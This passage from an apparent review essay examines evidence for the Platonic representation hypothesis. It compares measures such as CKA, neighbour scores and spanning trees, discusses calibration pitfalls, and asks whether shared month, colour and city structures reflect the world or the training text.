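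From these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that neural networks converge on which inputs are near which, or shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis and named it after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things in his *Categories*. If two models had the same distances between all inputs, each input would also have the same neighbours in both, but the reverse doesn't follow. For example, each month could have the same nearest neighbours in two models even if the months formed a round ring in one and a slightly flattened ring in the other.

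### Are global relations shared too?

CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, while the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that either difference could explain why only the neighbour score kept its trend. To separate these explanations, the researchers needed a global measure that ignores exact distances.

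The score compares the two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the inputs. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. For the wolf, dog, cat, tennis ball and lemon, the vision model's positions were 0, 1, 3, 8 and 9, and the language model's were 0, 4, 3, 7 and 12. The vision tree links wolf–dog, dog–cat, cat–tennis ball and tennis ball–lemon. The language tree links wolf–cat, cat–dog, dog–tennis ball and tennis ball–lemon. Two of the four links, dog–cat and tennis ball–lemon, are in both trees, so the score is 0.5.

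After null calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You et al. conclude that models converge on global relations as well as local ones.

They then made both scores depend on distance. Each shared neighbour or link received the weight

exp(−|log a − log b| / τ),

where a and b are its lengths in the two models after rescaling. Here τ is a tolerance and has nothing to do with the calibration threshold. The table gives the weight of a link whose length differs by 10%, and the share of the original average scores that remained.

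| Tolerance τ | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter tolerance inevitably lowers the scores, but it also flattened their rise with model size. The local and global scores weakened at almost the same rate, so You et al. argue that the contrast between relations and distances matters more than the one between local and global. But a flat trend is hard to interpret when nearly all the weights are close to zero. The figures for τ = 0.1 are roughly what we would expect if shared links typically differed in length by about 10%. That is fairly close agreement, although distances in high-dimensional spaces are often similar anyway.

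Shi and colleagues question whether the tree score is global. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. If it didn't, we could shorten the tree by adding that link and removing a longer one from the resulting loop. In the vision model's tree, three of the four links join an input to its nearest neighbour. The exception is the link from the cat to the tennis ball, which connects the animals to the other two objects. Shi and colleagues call such links bridges.

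In 136 pairs of real vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links joined nearest neighbours, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The models also shared more bridges than expected by chance in at least 93% of pairs, so they have some larger-scale relations in common. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this part of the agreement grows with model size, as global convergence would require.

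### A lattice of criteria

These studies may disagree partly because some use stricter measures than others. Shi and colleagues rank the measures by what exact agreement on one would guarantee about the others.

| The two models agree on | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| all distances | the claim of the Platonic hypothesis |
| all distances, up to one scale factor | CKA |
| the order of all distances, from shortest to longest | – |
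| each input's ranking of all the others | – |
| each input's k nearest neighbours | the neighbour score |

Exact agreement in any row guarantees exact agreement in every row below it. The minimum spanning tree belongs on a separate branch, because the order of all distances determines it, but the tree and the neighbour lists don't determine each other. The criteria therefore form a lattice rather than a single scale from weak to strong. A full criterion also specifies the largest acceptable mismatch, the number of inputs and neighbours, how to choose the layers and whether to calibrate.

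This is why several conclusions can be true of the same models. The Platonic hypothesis makes a top-row claim, but its main evidence is from the bottom row. CKA can fall while every neighbour list stays the same, since stretching all the long distances changes the similarities but not the order of the neighbours.

Measured agreement also falls as the number of inputs grows. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections of captioned pictures. Each model's nearest neighbours were better matches there, but they were often no longer the same for the vision and language models. Shi and colleagues measured a similar decline. With k fixed at 10, the median neighbour score fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384.

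They attribute at least part of the fall to a change of scale. The ten nearest of 16,384 images are much closer together than the ten nearest of 256, so the two models have to agree on finer distinctions. When k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion to the number of images, the score stayed nearly stable. The chance level also fell, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the score went from roughly twice the chance level to 14 times. The decline shows that the models share rough groupings much more than fine ones, but not that their agreement was spurious.

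Gröger and colleagues suggest that models may share neighbours but not distances because different training methods stretch distances without changing their order. Shi and colleagues prove that this is possible in a small mathematical model of contrastive learning, which trains a network to bring related inputs together and push others apart. In their model, two versions of the training objective led to the same order of distances but different geometry.

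Real vision and language models don't fit this explanation well. Shi and colleagues tried to convert one model's squared distances into the other's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that never decreases. In the median pair, the curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch than the line did. So the models differ in which distances are longer, not only in how much longer they are.

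### How calibration can remove a trend

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with calibrating the best score from many layers. The chance level of CKA depends on effective dimension, which varies between layers. Suppose one pair of layers has a score of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.05, while another has a score of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.40. The best real score is the first pair's 0.50, but the second pair usually scores highest in the shuffled data, so the threshold is about 0.40. Calibration then reduces 0.50 to 0.17, whereas calibrating the first pair alone would reduce it only to 0.47.

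Calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one if the highest chance level grows faster with model size than the highest real score. Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the best CKA score, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
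| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, and survived in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the models, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

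Their explanation is incomplete. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best should have solved the problem if it came only from applying one layer's threshold to another layer's score. They expected this to preserve the direction of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the correlation still fell to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

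The versions of CKA that correct for width have a chance level of zero in every layer, so a calibrated maximum shouldn't distort them. In Shi and colleagues' model families, calibration changed their trends by at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues saw the corresponding correlation fall from 0.65 to −0.01. The discrepancy is puzzling, although the two results aren't directly comparable, because Gröger and colleagues combined all the language models while Shi and colleagues looked within each family.

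Even the neighbour trend depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before scaling each activation to length 1. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trends with model size were then 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score, but scaling alone reversed them to −1.00 and −0.92. A few extreme values can apparently determine whether larger models look more or less like vision models. This affects the evidence for the Aristotelian hypothesis as much as that for the Platonic one.

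A different comparison gives some support for global agreement. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives each word a vector, the change at a chosen layer that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. For image classifiers, each possible label gets a vector instead. The vectors from vision and language models mostly matched after a single rotation. A rotation preserves all distances, so this is stricter agreement than shared neighbours. When the researchers rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it to a vision–language model's activations for part of an image, the model's output named a different object there. These vectors describe how activations affect the output, so the finding doesn't settle whether the activations for pictures and captions converge globally.

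### More agreement on the wrong answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found that language models' activations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed than on problems that most of them solved. If models converge on reality, we might expect them to agree most on the questions they understand. Usama and Chang gave 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the activations at the last token of each problem. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters left the gap about the same.

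The pattern depends on the subject. Models were clearly more alike on hard problems than on easy ones in science and misconceptions, but the difference was negligible in common sense (0.007). In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

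Attention was also more spread out on harder problems. A model that can't find the relevant words may average over the whole text, which would make its activations less distinctive. This would explain the pattern, but the evidence is only correlational.

The scores are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang used CKA without null calibration. They had only 201 hard and 224 easy problems (n), while a 3-billion-parameter Llama has 3,072 dimensions (d). For random data, the formula d/(n + d) gives about 0.94 for the hard set and 0.93 for the easy set, so a score of 0.897 is not by itself evidence of strong agreement. The difference between hard and easy problems is more reliable, because the two chance levels are close and the neighbour score shows the same difference (0.645 against 0.584).

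Chance levels cast more doubt on their conclusion that models read a problem similarly but reason about it differently. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The later score is well below the 0.79 that random data would give for 800 problems and 3,072 dimensions, so the later activations must vary along far fewer directions, which lowers their chance level too. Some of the drop in CKA may reflect this change rather than a loss of agreement.

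The results count against the idea that agreement indicates correct reasoning. They are less of a problem for the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns how models represent their inputs. Two models could represent a difficult question accurately and in the same way, and both still answer it incorrectly.

### Are untrained models more alike?

Usama and Chang found that models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. If training brings models closer to a shared picture of reality, it should raise the score. They conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from the shared transformer design, and that training makes models less alike.

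The width effect could explain part of this difference, because training can change the effective dimension, and with it the chance level, even though d/n is the same for both groups. The trained and untrained models have the same numbers of dimensions and layers and received the same 800 problems. If an untrained model's activations vary more evenly in all directions, two untrained models will score higher on CKA even when they have nothing in common. Shuffling the problems for both groups would show how much of the difference comes from this.

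*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found the same reversal in the middle layers of one pair of models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, and attributes it to a few dimensions with very large values, which dominate CKA more strongly in trained models. Such dimensions would also lower the effective dimension, which fits the explanation above.

However, the neighbour score was also higher for Usama and Chang's untrained models than for their trained ones (0.592 compared with 0.435). The score's chance level is around 1% and doesn't depend on width or effective dimension, so the untrained models do share neighbours. This is plausible, because even random weights will usually give similar activations to problems with similar wording or length.

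*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) found that untrained language models from different families shared about 35% of their neighbours. But trained and untrained models shared only 20–40%, so training replaces most of the original neighbours. The agreement between trained models may therefore be learned rather than left over from their design, even if the total score is lower after training.

Other comparisons found that training does make models more alike. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested seven unrelated language models on 200 questions about misconceptions, from the same collection that Usama and Chang used. The models were much more similar with their trained weights than with random ones, and the trained models remained highly similar after a correction for the bias in CKA. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports alignment 30 to 100 times higher for encoders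 trained without labels than for untrained versions. Whether training makes models more alike therefore seems to depend on the inputs, the models and the method of comparison, so the figure of 0.864 can't serve as a general baseline.

### Which claims the studies test

These studies mostly bear on the Platonic hypothesis's claims about similarity and capability, and much less on its claim about reality.

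| Study | Models are similar | Similarity grows with capability | The shared representation reflects reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues | yes, above chance | yes for neighbours, mostly no for global measures | not tested |
| You and colleagues | yes for neighbours and tree links | yes, but less so as distances count more | not tested |
| Shi and colleagues | yes, to a degree that depends on the criterion | open for global measures | not tested |
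| Usama and Chang | yes, but perhaps because of design | not tested | questioned, because similarity doesn't track correct answers |

Null calibration can't test the third claim, because shuffling the captions shows whether two models agree more than chance, but not why. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and argues that a stronger version of the hypothesis may require examining what models use their representations for. It also suggests that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation. That worry is reasonable for the CKA trend, but less so for the neighbour score, which hardly changed under calibration.

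## Are models converging on the world or on the text?

Tiblias and colleagues found the same shape for the same temporal concept in most of the models they studied. They infer that "all language models eventually converge to similar structures" and count this in favour of the Platonic hypothesis. For that inference to work, the models must also share a geometry and not just a type of shape, they must become more alike as they improve, and the representation they approach must reflect the world, not just the texts they have all read.

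### Two rings with different distances

Even when a circle is the best fit out of seven options in both Llama and Qwen, their rings can differ. Suppose one model places the months on a round ring and the other on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. Shape-fitting would give both models a perfect score for a circle. The mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 2 would also be a perfect 1, because each month's two nearest neighbours are the months before and after it in both models. CKA would be only 0.86, because the distances between months differ. If January and July lie at the two ends of the ellipse, they are twice as far apart as April and October, whereas on the round ring the two distances are equal.

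A shared shape is therefore evidence that models agree on which values are neighbours, but much weaker evidence that they agree on distances. You et al. found the same contrast when comparing vision models with language models, and again in 143 pairs of video and text models. It persisted when they replaced ordinary distance with one that adapts to how the data spread around each point. With a tolerance of 0.01, about 3% of the original scores remained under the adapted distance, compared with nearly 6% under the ordinary one.

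Tiblias and colleagues fitted each model separately for temporal concepts, so their scores don't show how closely the distances in one model's ring match those in another's. The evidence is better for numbers, because Štefánik and colleagues compared the similarity of every pair of numbers across models.

### Agreement without growth

The shapes were the same in Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, so the agreement was stable across sizes, but the hypothesis predicts that it grows with size. For the four seasons, the fit became slightly worse as the models got larger, with scores of 7.03, 6.63 and 6.05, or errors of about 3%, 4% and 5%. Tiblias and colleagues ran the two larger models with their weights rounded to 4 bits, which may explain some of the decline. Agreement on which of seven shapes fits best also can't rise once every model has the same shape, and GPT-2, released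 in 2019, already had rings for the weekdays and months.

A defender could reply that models converged early on concepts as common as the months and are still converging on rarer ones. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* gives this reply some support. It compared language models with text-embedding models on English words, grouped by frequency into sets of 500. The models shared more neighbours for common words, and the drop in agreement for rarer words was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, just as the error in an average depends on sample size. The trend remained among single-token words and within a single part of speech. A fair test of whether agreement is growing would therefore need less common cycles, such as the months of the Islamic calendar.

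Similar training text could also explain stable agreement more simply. Karkada and colleagues derived the month ring from how often words appear near one another, so any model that captures those counts, weak or strong, should have the ring. Models that learned from similar text would therefore agree at every size, without becoming more alike as they grow.

### An endpoint made of co-occurrences

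Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical candidate for the representation that models are approaching. They imagine a world made up of a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into a picture, and a writer turns it into a sentence. Both mappings are one-to-one, so no two events share a picture or a sentence.

A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell whether they come from nearby moments or from random ones. For two observations a and b, the odds that they come from nearby moments are proportional to how often they occur close together compared with chance. The logarithm of that ratio is their pointwise mutual information (PMI). If the learner scores a pair by the dot product of its two embeddings, the best possible embedding satisfies

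f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c,

where c is a constant. Because the observations are one-to-one, two pictures occur close together exactly as often as the two events they show, and so do the two sentences. If rain and open umbrellas occur together four times as often as chance would produce, the PMI is log 4 = 1.39 for the events, the pictures and the words alike. A vision model and a language model trained separately would therefore reach the same kernel.

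Besides unlimited data and perfect training, this requires a PMI table that dot products can reproduce, which means one with no negative eigenvalues. Huh and colleagues prove that adding a suitable constant to every entry achieves this if different events never co-occur more than chance would produce and each event recurs close to itself often enough. If there are twelve events and the strongest pair co-occurs twice as often, relative to chance, as the weakest, then to meet the second condition each event would have to recur near itself 4,096 times as often, relative to chance, as the weakest pair co-occurs. They call the requirement somewhat strict and argue that models can converge without matching the table exactly.

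Real text is unlikely to meet the condition. The closely related table that Karkada and colleagues calculated from Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and adding a constant to every entry can remove at most one negative eigenvalue.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* raises this problem and several others:

- The PMI table may differ between datasets, and between text and images.
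- An embedding with a few thousand dimensions can match a table for billions of inputs only if a few patterns account for most of it.
- Models such as CLIP also learn a scaling factor during training, which changes the best solution.
- Most language models learn by predicting the next token, so a proof about contrastive learners doesn't cover them.

Karkada and colleagues partly answer the second objection. A hidden variable that affects many words, such as the season, produces a few very large eigenvalues, and an embedding can capture those even if it misses the rest. Gemma's month ring also resembles the one they predicted from word counts, which suggests that the mechanism extends beyond contrastive learners. Huh and colleagues present the PMI kernel as only one possible endpoint, so the hypothesis could be true even if models don't converge on that kernel.

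### The same mechanism, two interpretations

Karkada and colleagues' theory of the month ring is nearly the same as Huh and colleagues' theory of the Platonic endpoint. In both, a hidden cause makes some observations likely to occur together, and the model learns representations that match this pattern. The hidden cause is the time of year in the first theory and an event in the second. Huh and colleagues' theory also requires co-occurrence counts in the text to equal those in the world, while Karkada and colleagues' theory requires only the counts in the text, however they came about.

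Both theories predict a ring for the months, so finding one doesn't show which is right. Their predictions differ where writers describe the world unevenly. For example, the Wikipedia timeline has kinks at the two world wars, although wartime years are no longer than others, so the representation there follows the text.

### Colours in words and pixels

Colour words let researchers compare language models with human perception, a standard that comes from neither models nor text. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. They placed each word at the average position of the colour samples that 51 Americans had given that name. For the 18 most common words, they calculated the rank correlation between the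 words' similarities in CIELAB and their similarities in BERT and two related language models. They also trained a linear map from each model's representations to CIELAB and measured how much more of the variation it explained than a map trained on shuffled colours.

| Source of the colour representations | Rank correlation | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 0.24 | 76% |
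| ELECTRA (large) | 0.23 | 78% |
| fastText word embeddings | 0.23 | 72% |
| PMI counts | 0.11–0.17 | 70–72% |

The models learned something about how colours look without seeing any, though the rank correlations are modest. Most of what they learned is also available from simple co-occurrence counts, as the PMI theory predicts.

The match improved with size, from a correlation of 0.08 in the smallest version of BERT to 0.24 in the largest, although the medium-sized version scored slightly below the small one. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than agreement between models, because it measures progress towards something outside the models. But the evidence covers only 18 words and one family of early models.

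How closely the models' representations of colour words match CIELAB depends on how people use the words. Words that describe many different things matched better than words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death". Warm colours also matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects people care about are more often warm-coloured than their backgrounds.

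Huh and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 colour words and added photographs. They counted which colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a set of small images, converted the counts to pointwise mutual information, and used multidimensional scaling to produce a three-dimensional layout. The layout roughly resembled the perceptual colour space CIELAB and the layouts from two language models.

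The similarity between the colour layouts from images and text is the researchers' best case for a common cause outside the text. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours because surfaces and lighting usually change gradually, which has little to do with why someone writes "red" near "orange". However, the image layout came directly from counts of neighbouring pixel colours, not from a trained vision model, and the researchers show the match in plots without scoring it.

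The common cause may also be human vision. The wavelengths of visible light form a line, with red and violet at opposite ends. Colours form a wheel because of how the eye and brain process light, and cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained models share a structure but reject the Platonic conclusion. They propose three other possible sources: the algorithms that produce embeddings, the conditions in which people live on Earth, and the way human brains process information, which fits the case of the colour wheel.

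Human descriptions can still carry information about the world. In research on smell that Ramidi and Scharp review, a classifier given only a molecule's chemical properties predicted which words people use for its smell. It scored 0.7 to 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on those words could therefore learn something about chemistry, but only about differences that people can smell.

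### Spheres, seasons and decimal numbers

Other shared shapes differ in how much they depend on people.

| Shared shape | What it matches | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Cities on a sphere | positions on the Earth | which cities they write about |
| Months in a ring | the yearly cycle | the division into twelve |
| Weekdays in a ring | the seven-day week | the whole cycle |
| Colours on a wheel | human colour vision | the visual system and the names |
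| Number waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 | decimal notation | the choice of base |

Cities provide the strongest evidence that models are converging on the world. In all three models that Tiblias and colleagues tested, a sphere fitted the representations of cities better than a flat map did, with distance errors about 14–17% smaller, although the models chose the right person in only about half of the prompts. Writers rarely mention the Earth's curvature when they discuss two cities, so it seems to have entered the text indirectly, through many statements about distances, neighbours and journeys. Two models could share this sphere because they were trained on the same books, but those books are consistent with one another because they describe places on a round Earth.

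Numbers provide the strongest evidence that models are converging on the text. Whole numbers have no preferred base, and divisibility by 7 is as much a property of them as divisibility by 5. Yet the waves that models share have periods that suit decimal notation, and Fu and colleagues got different periods when they trained networks in base 15. If models were converging on the numbers themselves, we would expect properties unrelated to base ten to become easier to read from models as they improve. A probe can read remainders after division by 7 from DeepSeek-V3, which hints at this, but that is only one model.

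The seasons show how models can converge on one point of view. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts assume the Gregorian calendar and the seasons of the northern hemisphere, and that their models learned mainly from English text. They suggest that accurate answers and clear shapes may be signs of this bias. The months would form the same four clusters in Sydney, but the cluster of December, January and February would be summer instead of winter. A model that always picks the person born in July as the one born in summer has learned the usual perspective of its texts, and other models trained on similar texts will give the same answer.

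Comparing more models of the same kind can't separate these causes, even with Gröger and colleagues' null calibration. Models that learn from something other than human descriptions would be more informative. Li and colleagues took a step in that direction by training predictors on simulated mazes and ropes, although they built those predictors on vision models that had learned from photographs.

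### Shared attributes instead of shared distances

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes a different answer to what representations align towards. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, in which a representation is a weighted sum of a few feature directions. Here the features are an object's attributes, and the sum also includes noise. Which attributes appear depends only on the object, so it is the same for all models. The directions and weights depend on the model, and the noise depends on how much data the model was trained on. A wolf and a dog are close in every good model because both are furry animals with four legs, but how close they are depends on how strongly the model represents each attribute. This would explain why models agree more on which objects are neighbours than on the distances between them.

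To test the idea, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations of captioned photographs. The sets came from language models, text-embedding models, image models, and models trained on both text and images. The sparse features usually shared more neighbours across models than the original representations did, especially between text and images. Most exceptions were pairs of models that use the same kind of data. When the researchers paired the features of two models as well as possible, the match was thousands of standard deviations better than with shuffled objects. Simply subtracting each model's average representation also increased agreement in every pair.

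These results are good evidence that models share information about which objects have which attributes. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds in the largest ones. It is also unclear whether the attributes come from the world or from human descriptions, because people chose the photographs and wrote the captions.

This theory describes clusters better than rings. It assumes that attribute directions are nearly at right angles and treats any remaining overlap as a bias of the model. But neighbouring months on an even ring are only 30° apart, which gives a cosine of 0.87. If each month is an attribute, this overlap records the order of the months. Different models share that order, and the co-occurrence theory explains why.

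### What is the ring about?

Even if every model had the same ring, it would not be obvious what the ring represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* bases this objection on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", so it can never be wrong. The state also correlates with the light reflected by the dog and with the image on the retina. Correlation alone doesn't determine which of these it represents.

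The month ring is ambiguous in the same way, because its positions correlate with the Earth's orbit, northern-hemisphere weather, the calendar, and the words that appear near "January". Similarity scores compare patterns of correlation, so even a high score can't establish which of these the ring reflects.

A defender of the hypothesis can make a weaker claim, that models converge on shared statistics, whatever those statistics describe. Huh and colleagues allow for this by saying that an "event" may be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. The weaker claim avoids Fodor's problem, but it makes the hypothesis less interesting because the statistics of text would then count as reality. Huh and colleagues also need the stronger claim when they compare their view with convergent realism, which holds that science is converging on the truth.

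A whole pattern of relations can narrow down what its parts represent. In a study that Ramidi and Scharp describe, Schnaus and colleagues matched images to class names using only the similarities within each set, with no labelled pairs. They reached 51.1% accuracy on ten classes, compared with 10% for guessing. But this works only if the pattern is irregular. A perfectly even ring of twelve months looks the same after any of twelve rotations, with or without a reflection, so there are 24 equally good ways to label it. The symmetry that explains the ring also makes it impossible to tell from the ring alone which point is January. Only the months' links to other words, such as "ski" and "beach", can settle which point is which.

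The defender can also appeal to how the model uses the ring. *The Concept of Representation in ML* itself suggests this response, drawing on theories that tie what a state represents to its function. In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, a state can get its function from learning as well as evolution, provided that it reliably helps the system succeed. Engels and colleagues have already provided some of the evidence. When they moved August to October's position on the ring, the models changed their answers to match. The position therefore plays a role in producing correct answers, and it can also be wrong, because a model that puts August in October's place will give the wrong month.

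This is the best reply available, but it doesn't yet support convergence on the world over convergence on the text. During pretraining, a language model succeeds when it predicts the next token, so the function of its ring could be to track how people write about months rather than the months themselves. The two usually coincide, so researchers need cases where they differ. For example, they could tell a model that Alice lives in Sydney and was born in January, ask whether she was born in summer, and check whether the activation for her birthday moves to the summer cluster.
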